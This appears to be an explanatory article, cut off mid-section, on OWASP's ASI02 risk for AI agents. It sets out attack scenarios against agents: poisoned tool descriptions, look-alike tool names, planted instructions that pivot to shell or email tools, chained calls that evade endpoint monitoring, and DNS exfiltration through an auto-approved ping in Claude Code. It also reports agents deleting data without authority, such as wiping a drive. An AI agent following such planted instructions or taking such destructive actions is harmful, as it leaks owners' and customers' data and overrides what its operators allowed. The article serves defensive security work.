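# ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

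## How OWASP defined tool misuse, first as T2 and then as ASI02

Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) is the second entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks for AI agents published in December 2025. It covers agents that use legitimate tools, within their permissions, in unsafe or unintended ways, such as deleting important records or emailing a customer file to a stranger. The entry restates an older item, T2 (Tool Misuse), from a longer OWASP guide. The two definitions overlap heavily but differ on whether tool misuse requires an attacker.

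OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that produces guidelines, educational material and tools for software security. Its best-known publication is a list of the ten most critical risks in web applications, which Berenstein (2025) describes as an industry standard in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*. OWASP's work on AI is part of its GenAI Security Project, where the Agentic Security Initiative writes the material on agents. The "ASI" in codes such as ASI02 comes from the initiative's initials. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the initiative's output as a suite of five connected documents.

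### Agents, tools and the tool call

An agent is software in which a language model decides the steps of a task and carries them out by calling tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* uses the example of an invoice to contrast agents with conventional software. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to proceed or escalate. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools, and adapt when information is missing. The developer cannot specify in advance every sequence of actions the agent will take.

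A tool is a function that the agent can call to act outside the model, such as a database query, an email sender or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model generates structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as `lookup_order(order_id="4417")`. Code outside the model reads that text, runs the function with whatever credentials the developer gave the agent, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces an answer or another call. Developers know this as function calling, and it is one of the forms of tool use in OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), the guide that contains T2.

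The order database can check the agent's credentials, but the call doesn't record why the model chose that function or where the order number came from. A call prompted by the customer's question therefore looks the same as one prompted by a sentence somebody planted in a web page.

Planted sentences of that kind are prompt injections, meaning text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. *Agentic Security* (2026), a set of slides by John Sotiropoulos, co-lead of the Agentic Security Initiative, distinguishes direct injections, which override the developer's instructions to the model, from indirect ones, which arrive through external sources. A typical source of indirect injection is an email that the agent has to summarise. OWASP traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions in agents. The model's input contains both the user's request and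 the text of a stranger's email.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting to tools and reading descriptions of them. The agent runs a client, which connects to a server that provides the tool. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agent security in healthcare, treats MCP as further extending an agent's exposure because it gives agents an open route to external tools, resources and prompts. With MCP, someone outside the company may also have written the tool descriptions that the model reads.

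### T2, the earlier definition

The threats guide is older than the Top 10. Tech Jacks Solutions dates its first edition, version 1.0a, to February 2025 and counts fifteen threats in it. Version 1.1 came out in December 2025 and lists seventeen. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, calls version 1.1 a "minor update" that synchronises the guide with the new list.

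Version 1.1 defines T2 twice, in a summary table and in a longer description. In the table, tool misuse occurs when attackers manipulate agents "to abuse their integrated tools through deceptive prompts or commands" while the agents operate within their authorized permissions. The longer description adds that this leads to unauthorized data access, system manipulation or resource exploitation. There, OWASP also distinguishes tool misuse from traditional exploits because an agent can chain tools, calling several in sequence so that their combined effect differs from that of any one call. Each step may look legitimate, which makes the attack hard to detect.

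An agent can give someone unauthorized access while staying within its own permissions, because the permissions belong to the agent and not to the person behind the request. A support agent, for example, may need the right to read every customer's record because it has to serve every customer. An attacker who talks it into reading out somebody else's record has no such right, yet the incident would appear in a log as a series of permitted reads. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a requester with less authority tricks it into using its authority for them.

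*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) applies the OWASP threats to cars that run AI agents. For T2, it describes how deceptive input can make an agent choose the wrong tool, pass harmful parameters to the right one, or chain calls in an unintended sequence. The paper says the agent "often" stays within its permissions while this happens, which is slightly looser than OWASP's definition, where staying within them is a condition.

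The summary table also places Agent Hijacking inside T2. OWASP uses the term for an agent that takes in data an attacker has manipulated and then executes unintended actions, possibly including malicious tool calls. T2 is therefore broad, covering both how an attacker gains influence over an agent (hijacking) and what the agent then does with its functions (tool misuse). The guide also lists Agent Hijacking under T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, as one common way of redirecting an agent's objectives. A poisoned email that makes an agent forward confidential files thus fits T2 and T6 equally well.

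At least part of this wording, including the permission condition, goes back to the first edition. Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*, a report on the fifteen-threat version, quotes a definition with the same ending as the longer description in version 1.1, including the phrase "while staying within granted permissions". The sentence on Agent Hijacking can be confirmed only for version 1.1. Briefly also singles out tool misuse as the main novel threat in a list whose other items mostly overlap with known threats to chatbots and similar systems.

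### How the Top 10 came about

A guide with seventeen threats, a decision path and five playbooks suits a team that is already modelling threats to its own system, but it is a lot for somebody who wants to know where to begin. Sotiropoulos says the first goal of the Top 10 is to focus on the top risks, with examples and mitigations, building on what the initiative had already published. On its resource page, dated 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) likewise calls the list a "clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents, and labels it the 2026 edition.

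The press release followed on 10 December, and in it OWASP (2025) reported more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology providers. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reports that the list was announced at the Black Hat Europe conference. Sotiropoulos chaired the Top 10, Keren Katz of the security company Tenable co-led it, and Ron F. Del Rosario co-leads the wider initiative. The three write of "hundreds" of contributors and thousands of comments. Their figure may differ from the press release's only because they count contributors differently.

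An expert review board provided a further check, with members from organisations including the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle. Sotiropoulos also lists Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan among the bodies that took part in a public consultation. The review was broad and the reviewers know the field, but some of them work for companies that sell security products for agents. The list rests on their judgement, informed by incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a publicised case to most entries, but neither their post nor the press release gives figures to explain why tool misuse comes second.

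In late November 2026 the December 2025 edition was still the one on OWASP's resource page.

### The definition of ASI02, clause by clause

ASI02 starts with the causes of tool misuse. *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues from the agent-monitoring company Galileo, lists four reasons agents misuse legitimate tools: prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions.

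Only prompt injection implies an attacker. Misalignment means that the model pursues something other than what its developers or users wanted. An agent meant to close support tickets quickly might start issuing unapproved refunds because refunds close tickets. Delegation, the handing of a task from one agent to another, becomes unsafe when the second agent receives the task without its limits. A planning agent might pass "fix this account" to a billing agent that has no way to find out that the customer had only asked a question. Ambiguous instructions can also cause harm, as when a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and loses the only copy of a contract.

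The definition then lists harms. Data exfiltration is moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. Tool output manipulation means that later steps or human readers rely on false results. In workflow hijacking, a business process such as approving refunds serves someone else's purpose. According to Bhavsar and colleagues, the entry also lists features of agents that make these harms more likely, including memory and the freedom to select tools during a task.

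The last clause, which Chris Hughes, who sat on the review board, quotes in his newsletter Resilient Cyber, limits the entry to cases where an agent stays within its permissions but uses a genuine tool in a way that is "unsafe or unintended". The examples that follow are deleting valuable data, over-invoking costly APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another's services) and exfiltrating information. The clause doesn't cover an attacker who steals the agent's password or a counterfeit tool, which OWASP covers in ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) and ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) respectively.

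The word "unintended" leaves open whose intention counts. If a sales manager asks an agent for a bulk export of client data that company policy forbids, the manager intended the export but the company did not, so the clause covers the case only if the company's intention counts. OWASP presumably meant the company's intention, since it writes for the people who build and defend these systems.

The other is privilege escalation, which Bhavsar and colleagues include among the ways in which memory, tool selection and delegation can contribute to misuse. This seems to conflict with the condition that the agent stays within its privileges. The two are compatible if every call is within the agent's rights but the chain as a whole achieves something that no single permission was meant to allow. OWASP's threats guide describes such a case, in which an agent retrieves sensitive data through one tool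 and then embeds it in a response that the user can see. Still, OWASP seems to have had some trouble with this point when drafting the list. In a release-candidate summary of ASI02, which Sotiropoulos reproduces in his slides, agents misuse tools through "prompt manipulation or privilege control", but privilege control is not among the four causes in the published entry.

### What changed from T2 to ASI02

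| | T2, Tool Misuse (version 1.1) | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An attacker who manipulates the agent | Prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions |
| Tools | The agent's own integrated tools | Legitimate tools |
| Permissions | The agent stays within them | The agent stays within them |
| Harms named | Unauthorized data access, system manipulation, resource exploitation | Data exfiltration, manipulated tool output, workflow hijacking |
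| Hijacking of the agent | Part of T2 by name | A separate entry, ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) |
| Runaway use of paid services | Mainly under T4 (Resource Overload) | Part of ASI02 |

As the first row shows, T2 covers attackers who manipulate agents, while ASI02 covers agents that misuse tools for various reasons. If an agent deletes a production table, an investigator has to find the person who tricked it before T2 applies. ASI02 applies if the agent had permission to delete the table, the tool was genuine, and nobody responsible for the system wanted the deletion.

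Failures without an attacker are common enough in the public record to justify the wider definition. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events that came to light between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 92 describe safety failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. The registry also has 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 of which caused real harm. The 92 safety failures are not a count of ASI02 cases, and they don't give a failure rate, because the registry holds only what people disclosed, and a deleted database is more likely to reach the press than a near miss. The paper also compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and finds that an attacker triggers every one of those cases. A company that tested its agents only in that way would learn little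 about failures without an attacker, such as the one involving the shared folder.

Descriptions of ASI02 differ on whether misuse requires an attacker. A month after the release, Sotiropoulos still explained it through attackers, who influence the choice of tool or its arguments "via ambiguous or injected content". In that account, ambiguity is something the attacker exploits. Microsoft summarises the entry as misuse through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs, and the first two need no attacker. The wider reading, which includes misuse without an attacker, fits the entry better because the entry lists misalignment and ambiguous instructions as causes in their own right, alongside prompt injection. However, it means a security team will find both honest mistakes and intrusions under one code, and only the intrusions call for a search for the intruder.

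ASI02 also covers material that the guide treats separately from T2. Bhavsar and colleagues report that ASI02 maps to T2, T4 (Resource Overload) and T16 (Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse).

T4 is about attackers who exhaust an agent's computing power, its memory or the outside services it depends on. ASI02 takes over the part in which the agent exhausts these resources through its own tools, for example by calling a paid service in a loop. Such a loop can start from a plain error, whereas T4's longer description is about deliberate exhaustion. Other parts of T4 have little to do with tools, such as inputs that take a model a very long time to analyse.

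T16 covers the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, including MCP. It is relevant to ASI02 because of the risks in tool descriptions. If an attacker alters a description, or if it is merely vague, the agent may call the tool under false assumptions and leak data or trigger a privileged operation. It is debatable whether a tool with a falsified description is still a "legitimate tool", and the answer affects where ASI02 ends and ASI04 begins. The first edition of the guide had fifteen threats, so T16 and T17 were presumably added in version 1.1, the update that accompanied the Top 10.

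The mapping omits T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, although misalignment is one of ASI02's four causes. T7 covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP's guide describes the three threats in the mapping, T2, T4 and T16, as the work of attackers, so none of them covers misuse without an attacker, which ASI02 added.

ASI02 keeps the core of T2, in which the agent uses its own permissions to call genuine tools. A check on credentials alone will therefore pass harmful calls along with harmless ones. Version 1.1 of the guide still lists T2 under its old number and name, with the attacker and Agent Hijacking in the definition, so OWASP now has two current definitions of tool misuse.

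## The example attacks and how each one works

ASI02 illustrates its definition with common weaknesses and seven attack scenarios. The weaknesses are mostly poor design choices, such as giving a tool more rights than its job needs, and a team can check its own system for them before anything goes wrong. The scenarios briefly describe how an attacker exploits such choices, usually causing a leak.

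### The weaknesses

OWASP's volunteers drafted the entry in public. The first draft, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md* by M and Goodman, listed eight weaknesses, and reviewers commented on them line by line.

The first example is over-privileged tool access. The draft describes an agent that summarises email but whose mail tool can also send and delete messages without the user's confirmation. One reviewer asked whether this was just a classic permissions problem, and was told that it is "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem" and also one of the biggest issues with tool use. An agent makes the problem worse because it has the delete function in its list of tools, and any text that reaches the model can prompt a call to it. In a conventional email summariser, no code would call that function, so the extra permission would do nothing until someone broke in. Auth0's *How to Fix Five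 Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, written after the Top 10 came out, pairs the email example, in which the tool has too many functions, with a customer database tool that reaches too much data because it can read every customer's record.

Unvalidated input forwarding means that an agent passes model output to a tool without checking it. The draft's example is a shell command that wipes a disk, though a reviewer pointed out that any external tool could receive the output. The model may have based that output on a stranger's email, but developers may trust it because it comes from inside their own system.

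In unsafe browsing, a research agent follows malicious links, downloads malware or picks up hidden instructions. External data poisoning is broader. Misleading content from web pages, emails, files or the agent's memory steers the agent towards unsafe tool calls. In loop amplification, a planning agent repeatedly calls an expensive API, which runs up a bill or takes a service down.

These weaknesses overlap. For example, a research agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page and passes the resulting command to a shell shows three of them.

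The draft's other three examples were tool chaining, tool squatting (registering a malicious tool under a misleading name) and one agent persuading another to use its privileges. Reviewers thought chaining and persuasion belonged under ASI03, and the discussion of chaining ended in agreement to remove it. Chaining and misleading tool names still appear in the scenarios.

A reviewer also asked for a case without an adversary, in which an agent picks up a wrong figure while browsing and enters it as income in the company's accounts. The agent uses the right tool but gives it a wrong argument. This case would have fit ASI02's broad definition well but, judging by the list that Bhavsar and colleagues give, no scenario in the published entry resembles it.

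### Attacks on the agent's picture of its tools

In the tool poisoning scenario, the attacker controls a tool's description, its MCP descriptor or its schema (the formal list of parameters it accepts). For example, an attacker could change a currency converter's description to say that it needs the customer's account number. An agent using the converter supplies the number because it has only the description to rely on. The call looks permitted because the converter is on the agent's list of tools and the arguments match the schema. Whoever receives the converter's input then gets the account number. OWASP included an earlier version of this attack under T16, involving a tool registry shared by several agents.

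In the look-alike scenario, the attacker has to get a malicious tool into the agent's catalogue. The technique is called typosquatting, after the practice of registering misspelt web addresses to catch people who mistype. In Berenstein's summary, an agent tries to call a finance tool named `report_finance` and ends up calling a malicious one named `report`. Agents choose tools by matching names and descriptions to the task, and "report" is a reasonable match for a request to prepare the quarterly report. The call therefore looks normal in the log, even though it sends the company's figures to the attacker. The scenario fits awkwardly in ASI02 because the entry is about legitimate tools and this one is malicious.

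### Planted instructions and spare permissions

In an indirect injection that leads to a "tool pivot", the attacker hides an instruction in a document the agent will read as part of its job. The agent follows the instruction and calls a tool that the task didn't require. The agent had permission both to read the document and to use the tool. The harm depends on what the tool can do. With a shell, it may extend to most of what the agent's account can reach on the machine.

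Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, calls the general pattern a "return-to-tool" exploit. The name seems to refer to return-to-libc, an older technique in which an attacker reuses code already in a program instead of supplying new code. Here the attacker reuses the agent's tools. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a crafted support ticket that makes an agent steal credentials through its own approved calls. That attack also relied on an ordinary software flaw, which let it bypass the restrictions on a database connection that was supposed to be read-only. TrendAI found that the same pattern works against software that extracts data from passports or processes energy bills. These systems all accept documents from strangers and have privileged access.

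Bhavsar and colleagues illustrate the scenario with a hospital. Someone with editing rights to the internal wiki adds a hidden instruction to a treatment protocol, telling the agent to double the recommended opioid doses. An agent that prepares summaries for physicians retrieves the protocol and doubles the doses in its summary. This is a good example of indirect injection but a poor one of a pivot, because the agent retrieves and summarises as usual and never calls an unexpected tool. The danger is that a physician will trust the summary.

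In the over-privileged API scenario, a tool has broader permissions than the task requires, and somebody asks for something the extra permissions allow. The attack needs no hidden text. In an example from Bhavsar and colleagues, a customer's administrator tells a software company's agent that the contract has just been renewed, then requests the top plan and 500 additional seats. The agent checks that the account exists and makes the change, although the customer never bought that plan. The billing system accepts the call because the agent's credentials cover plan changes.

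In a banking example, an attacker posing as a new relationship manager asks the bank's agent to write the holdings and transaction history of every ultra-high-net-worth client to a shared table "so I can build my onboarding dashboard". The agent has legitimate access to the client data and the table, and the attacker can read the table with standard reporting software.

In both cases the attacker controls only an ordinary request containing a false claim. If the administrator had misunderstood the contract, the claim could be sincere, and the agent would still grant an unpaid upgrade. A search for suspicious instructions would find very little in either request.

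### A database query followed by an email

In the fourth scenario, an agent queries an internal system and forwards the results to an address the attacker controls. Snyk, a security company, gives the example of an agent called HelpDeskAI, which can look up customers in a customer relationship management (CRM) database and send email. Its developers have given the CRM tool access to all customers' records, although it needs only those of the customer who opened the ticket.

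1. A support ticket arrives that asks, among other things, for a confirmation to be sent externally.
2. The agent takes this wording as guidance on how to handle the ticket.
3. It looks the customer up in the CRM and gets back the whole profile, with past bills and the staff's own notes.
4. It concludes that the fastest way to "confirm restoration" is to summarise the profile and email it to the person who wrote in.

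An attacker who wrote the ticket now has the profile. The agent had permission for both the CRM lookup and the email, since a support agent has to look up customers and answer people outside the company.

Stricter rules for each tool, applied separately, might not help. If an agent serves two customers, Ortiz and Lund, it must be able to read each customer's record and email each customer. The database rule therefore has to allow both records, and the email rule both addresses. Together, those rules also allow the agent to read Lund's record and email it to Ortiz.

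If a company with 1,000 customers approves the lookup and the reply separately, it permits a million combinations of record and recipient. Only 1,000 of these send customers their own data, and the other 999,000 are leaks. Checking the record alone or the recipient alone can't distinguish the two, so the system must link the calls, for example by limiting the lookup to the customer whose ticket is open and the reply to that customer's registered address.

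A person who approves each call separately can make the same mistake. "Look up a customer" and "reply to the ticket" are both sensible requests on a help desk. The reviewer would have to notice that the reply's text came from another customer's record, which is harder when the agent has rewritten the record as a friendly summary.

A demonstration published by the Cloud Security Alliance shows a similar chain working on an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker knew the name of the agent's knowledge source (the reference data attached to it). They emailed the agent and within seconds received the source's entire contents at a personal address. The researchers had built a replica with about ten rows of data for the test, so nobody was harmed. They estimated that the technique could extract about 100 rows in a single iteration.

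Sotiropoulos gives a version that also destroys data. A tool accepts plain-language commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". The attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then uses its permitted email or webhook tools (a webhook is an automatic message to a web address) to send out the summary and the affected data.

### Chains that endpoint monitoring misses

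The sixth scenario also relies on chaining, but this time the chain evades endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which run on laptops and servers and look for signs of intrusion, such as known malware or a program behaving strangely. According to Bhavsar and colleagues, the agent combines calls that are each harmless into an outcome that no single call would produce.

Suppose a planted instruction makes an IT maintenance agent collect a server's logs with an administration script, compress them and upload them with a standard file-transfer program. These are routine tasks for administrators. The programs are genuine and the agent runs them under its own valid account, so an EDR product has no malicious file to find. Human intruders have long used the same approach, known as "living off the land", to avoid bringing in software that might be detected. With an agent, the attacker doesn't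 need to log in, because a sentence in a document the agent reads may be enough.

### The approved tool and the Claude Code case

Accounts of the seventh scenario, misuse of an approved tool, differ. Bhavsar and colleagues describe a runaway loop, citing a Taco Bell agent that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session. Berenstein describes a coding agent with permission to use `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker tricks the agent into pinging a remote server repeatedly, which leaks data through the resulting DNS lookups.

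The `ping` version is almost certainly OWASP's. The first draft already listed loop amplification among the weaknesses, so a scenario about it would add little, whereas `ping` is the sort of command that a developer approves without much thought. The repeated pings may have suggested a loop. The Taco Bell order is a doubtful example of one, since Bhavsar and colleagues also say that the agent did what it was told, and accepting an absurd quantity is a different fault from being unable to stop.

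The leak works through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Before a computer can ping a named server, it has to look up the name, and the query eventually reaches a DNS server run by the name's owner. If the name contains secret data, the owner can read it in the query, even if the ping fails. An approver who thinks of `ping` as a connection test will probably overlook this.

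Something very close to the scenario happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, except for commands on a built-in list. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the discoverer's account of the flaw, begins with `whoami`, which prints the current user's name. This command ran without approval even when a prompt injection had triggered it. The researcher searched the program's source code for `whoami`, found the list, and asked Claude to look for entries that an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which all perform DNS lookups.

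The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An attacker who could get text into Claude Code's input, such as through a project file, could make it read other files and send their contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4. The case is a researcher's demonstration rather than a known theft, but it fits ASI02's definition closely because the commands were genuine and Anthropic had approved them.

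### How the scenarios changed from T2

T2 has six scenarios of its own. Three describe what an agent does with its tools, and the other three describe ways an attacker can take over the agent.

| T2 scenario | What happens | Nearest match in the Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter pollution | A booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one | Over-privileged API, in part |
| Tool chain manipulation | A customer service agent extracts high-value customer records and emails them out | Internal query followed by external exfiltration |
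| Automated tool abuse | A document system generates and mass-distributes malicious files | None in ASI02 |
| Hijacking through memory | False information in the agent's memory leads to unauthorized actions in later sessions | ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) |
| Hijacking through a vector database | Planted content in a store that the agent searches by meaning leads to unsafe decisions | ASI06 |
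| Hijacking through prompt injection | The agent runs a malicious command in a shell | Indirect injection leading to a tool call |

The chained extraction of customer records remains almost unchanged. The memory and database scenarios in OWASP's guide now fit better under ASI06, and ASI02 loses little without them because neither names a tool that the agent misuses.

The over-privileged API is only a partial successor to parameter pollution. The booking agent needs permission to reserve seats, and 500 is a valid number, so the fault is more a missing limit on quantity than an excess permission. Bhavsar and colleagues nevertheless classify their own 500-seat case under the over-privileged API.

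Tool poisoning, the look-alike name, the escape from endpoint monitoring and the approved tool are new compared with T2, although T16 contains a forerunner of tool poisoning. T4 contains a forerunner of loop amplification, which the draft of ASI02 lists as a weakness.

The most important omission from the seven newer scenarios is mass phishing, in which a company's document system sends malicious files to large numbers of people, many of whom may have no connection with the company. The victims in the newer scenarios are mostly the agent's owner and its customers, so a team that worked only from those scenarios could easily overlook the harm its agent might do to strangers.

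## Where ASI02 ends and goal hijacking, privilege abuse and other entries begin

Several of the seven scenarios would fit another entry in the Top 10 just as well. The planted instruction that makes an agent call a shell also hijacks the agent's goal, and the look-alike finance tool is a supply-chain problem before any agent calls it. Four questions help to separate ASI02 from its neighbours:

- Did someone change what the agent was trying to do? That is ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack).
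- Did the agent act with authority it should not have had? That is ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse).
- Was the tool itself malicious or compromised? That is ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities).
- Did the misuse end with the agent running arbitrary code? That is ASI05 (Unexpected Code Execution).

ASI02 requires a legitimate tool and authorized privileges, so it excludes incidents that depend on excess authority or a malicious tool. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* likewise contrasts tool misuse with vulnerabilities that depend on privilege escalation or malware. ASI02 can still apply when an agent's goal has been changed, because prompt injection is one of its listed causes. ASI01 (goal hijacking) and ASI02 can therefore both apply to one incident, and they often do.

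TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI01 as malicious content that alters an agent's "objectives or decision path". Any injected text that leads to a different tool call has altered the decision path, so on this wording almost all tool misuse caused by injected text is also a goal hijack.

### One support agent, five incidents

Suppose a company runs a support agent with two tools, one that reads customer records and one that sends email.

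If a ticket contains a hidden line telling the agent to send another customer's billing history to an outside address, and the agent does so, the incident falls under both ASI01 and ASI02. It is ASI01 because the attacker replaced the agent's objective, and ASI02 because the leak went through two genuine tools that the agent had permission to use. Bhavsar and colleagues describe prompt injection as often the trigger and tool misuse as the consequence. The two labels lead to different fixes. Engineers addressing ASI01 look at why the agent treated text in a ticket as an instruction, while those addressing ASI02 look at why the email tool could send a billing history to an unknown address.

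OWASP's own examples show how close ASI01 and ASI02 are. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate ASI01 with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a "silent exfiltration" engine. Exfiltration is also the first harm in ASI02's definition. Under T6 (Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation), OWASP's threats guide lists an attacker who tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain tools to exfiltrate data or send unauthorized emails. This attack is almost the same as the customer-record scenario under T2.

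Goal hijacking and tool misuse can still occur separately. If a planted instruction makes the support agent tell customers that refunds have ended, the attacker has hijacked its goal without any tool call. When the administrator falsely claimed that a contract had been renewed, the agent misused the billing tool by acting on that claim, but its goal was still to serve the customer, as its developers intended.

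In the second incident, an administrator uses the support agent in the morning to close some accounts, and the agent keeps the administrator's access token. In the afternoon, a customer asks it to remove an old address. The agent uses the stored token and deletes the whole account, which its own credentials would not have allowed. This incident also requires no attacker. It is ASI03 because the agent used the administrator's authority. Auth0 lists caching credentials across sessions among the problems in that entry.

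In the third incident, the supplier's latest update to the email tool secretly copies every message to a stranger. The agent sends the right file to the right customer, but the file still leaks. This is ASI04 because the agent used the tool correctly and the fault is in the tool.

Both ASI02 and ASI04 cover tampering. In ASI02's tool poisoning scenario, the attacker alters a tool's description, and the agent then supplies data it would otherwise have withheld. One could separate the two entries by whether the tampering influenced the agent's decision or took effect after it. But OWASP's wording doesn't require that distinction, and TechRepublic's summary of ASI04 covers compromised tools that "alter behavior or expose data", which includes both kinds of tampering.

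In the fourth incident, the agent attaches Ortiz's contract to an email for Lund because the two files have similar names. Only ASI02 fits, because there is no attacker, the tools are genuine, and the agent has permission to send either file. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* opens with a real case of this type from December 2025, in which a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to "clear the project cache" and it deleted the entire D: drive.

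For the fifth incident, suppose the developers add a tool that runs Python code so that the agent can build spreadsheets. An attacker puts a script in a ticket, and the agent runs it. This is ASI05 because the attacker now chooses the program as well as the arguments.

The boundary with ASI05 is the least clear of the four. The equivalent threat in OWASP's guide is T11, Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks. One T11 scenario clearly involves code execution, with an agent writing scripts to set up cloud servers that include hidden commands to extract secrets and switch off logging. In another, an attacker uses ambiguous commands to make an email agent leak messages through POP3, an ordinary protocol for collecting mail. That attacker does not clearly introduce any code, and the scenario would fit better under T2. Conversely, T2 includes a scenario in which an agent runs a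 malicious shell command.

Some of this confusion is unavoidable with a shell. When a tool has a fixed set of functions, one can ask whether the agent chose an action the developers had offered or ran a program they had not foreseen. A shell accepts almost any command, so developers who provide one have also offered the agent programs they had not foreseen. TechRepublic's summary of ASI05 also mentions unsafe "commands" that an agent executes without proper isolation or review, and the deletion of the D: drive may well meet that description.

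### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, someone with less authority than an agent tricks it into acting for them. This falls between ASI02 and ASI03. OWASP's guide gives the example of an agent that can query a database but doesn't properly check the user's input and credentials, so an attacker can get it to run queries that the attacker couldn't run directly.

If Ortiz talks the support agent into showing him Lund's record, the classification depends on whether one checks the agent's rights or Ortiz's. The call is within the agent's privileges, as ASI02 requires, but it gives Ortiz access he should not have, which ASI03 addresses.

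According to Auth0, the published Top 10 puts confused deputy attacks under ASI03. This makes sense when the company knows who is asking, because the fix is to limit the agent to what that person may see. But OWASP has left at least one such case in ASI02, the scenario in which an internal query is followed by external exfiltration. The person who receives the data usually has no right to it, and the agent acts as that person's deputy.

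Auth0 also distinguishes the entries by treating over-privileged tools as a matter of which tools an agent can call, and ASI03 as a matter of how much access the agent gets once it connects to a service. For example, a finance executive might ask an agent that correctly has only a calendar tool to check today's meetings. If that tool logs in with the executive's full Google token, the token also gives access to email and documents. The distinction helps in this case but doesn't hold everywhere. Auth0's own example of an over-privileged tool is a database tool that can read every customer's record, which is also a matter of how much access the agent gets.

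### The argument over pull request 730

The volunteers who drafted ASI02 had trouble with the same boundaries. They submitted the first draft to OWASP's GitHub repository as pull request 730 (a proposed change that others can comment on before anyone accepts it). A reviewer praised the draft and asked the volunteers to deal with its "conflicts with ASI03 and ASI04".

The longest exchange in M and Goodman concerned a weakness called the cross-agent confused deputy, in which one agent convinces another to carry out privileged tasks. A reviewer thought this was an identity problem. One reply set out a test with two agents, A and B:

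- If A acts as somebody else, for example with a fake token or a forged signature, the case is one of identity.
- If A merely persuades B to run an operation that B already has authority to run, the case is tool misuse.
- If A does both, the case is an identity breach leading to tool misuse, with identity as the primary cause if the impersonation made the misuse possible.

The test is clear and agrees with the permission condition in ASI02. However, the published list classifies the case that prompted the test in line with the reviewer's view. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* places cross-agent confused deputy patterns "at the heart of ASI03", so anyone applying the test today would classify that weakness differently from OWASP.

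Other disputes ended differently, as a comparison of the draft with the final scenarios and defences shows.

| Matter in the draft | Reviewers' view | Place in the published list |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged tool access | A classic permissions problem, perhaps not specific to agents | ASI02, as the over-privileged API scenario |
| One agent persuading another to use its privileges | ASI03 | ASI03 |
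| Tool chaining | ASI03; an author agreed to remove it | ASI02, in two scenarios |
| Least privilege as a defence | ASI03 | ASI02 keeps it as a defence |
| A malicious helper agent that overstates what its tools can do | ASI04; an author agreed to remove it | Not among ASI02's seven scenarios |
| Poisoned or impersonated tools | ASI04, as the draft's introduction said | ASI02, in two scenarios |

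Another reply in the exchange about the cross-agent confused deputy distinguished escalating privileges from "selecting the wrong permissions in the first place". That distinction fits over-privileged access even better. An email summariser that deletes messages hasn't escalated its privileges, because its developers gave it the delete function. This is a good reason to keep the weakness in ASI02, as OWASP did.

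The change on poisoned tools is harder to explain. The draft's introduction sent readers to ASI04 if a tool was "poisoned, impersonated or malicious", and a reviewer said they loved the distinction. But the draft's own list of weaknesses included tool squatting, and the final entry departs further from the rule with scenarios for poisoned descriptions and look-alike names. One possible reason is that agents now find many of their tools while they are working, often through MCP, so choosing a tool is part of using it. An agent that picks a malicious tool called `report` instead of `report_finance` has also chosen the wrong tool.

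### Amazon Q, Replit and a breach in Mexico

Amazon Q is a coding agent for the editor VS Code. An attacker added a prompt to its GitHub repository, instructing the agent to "wipe the system to a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the altered version, 1.84.0, and it reached thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt did not work as intended.

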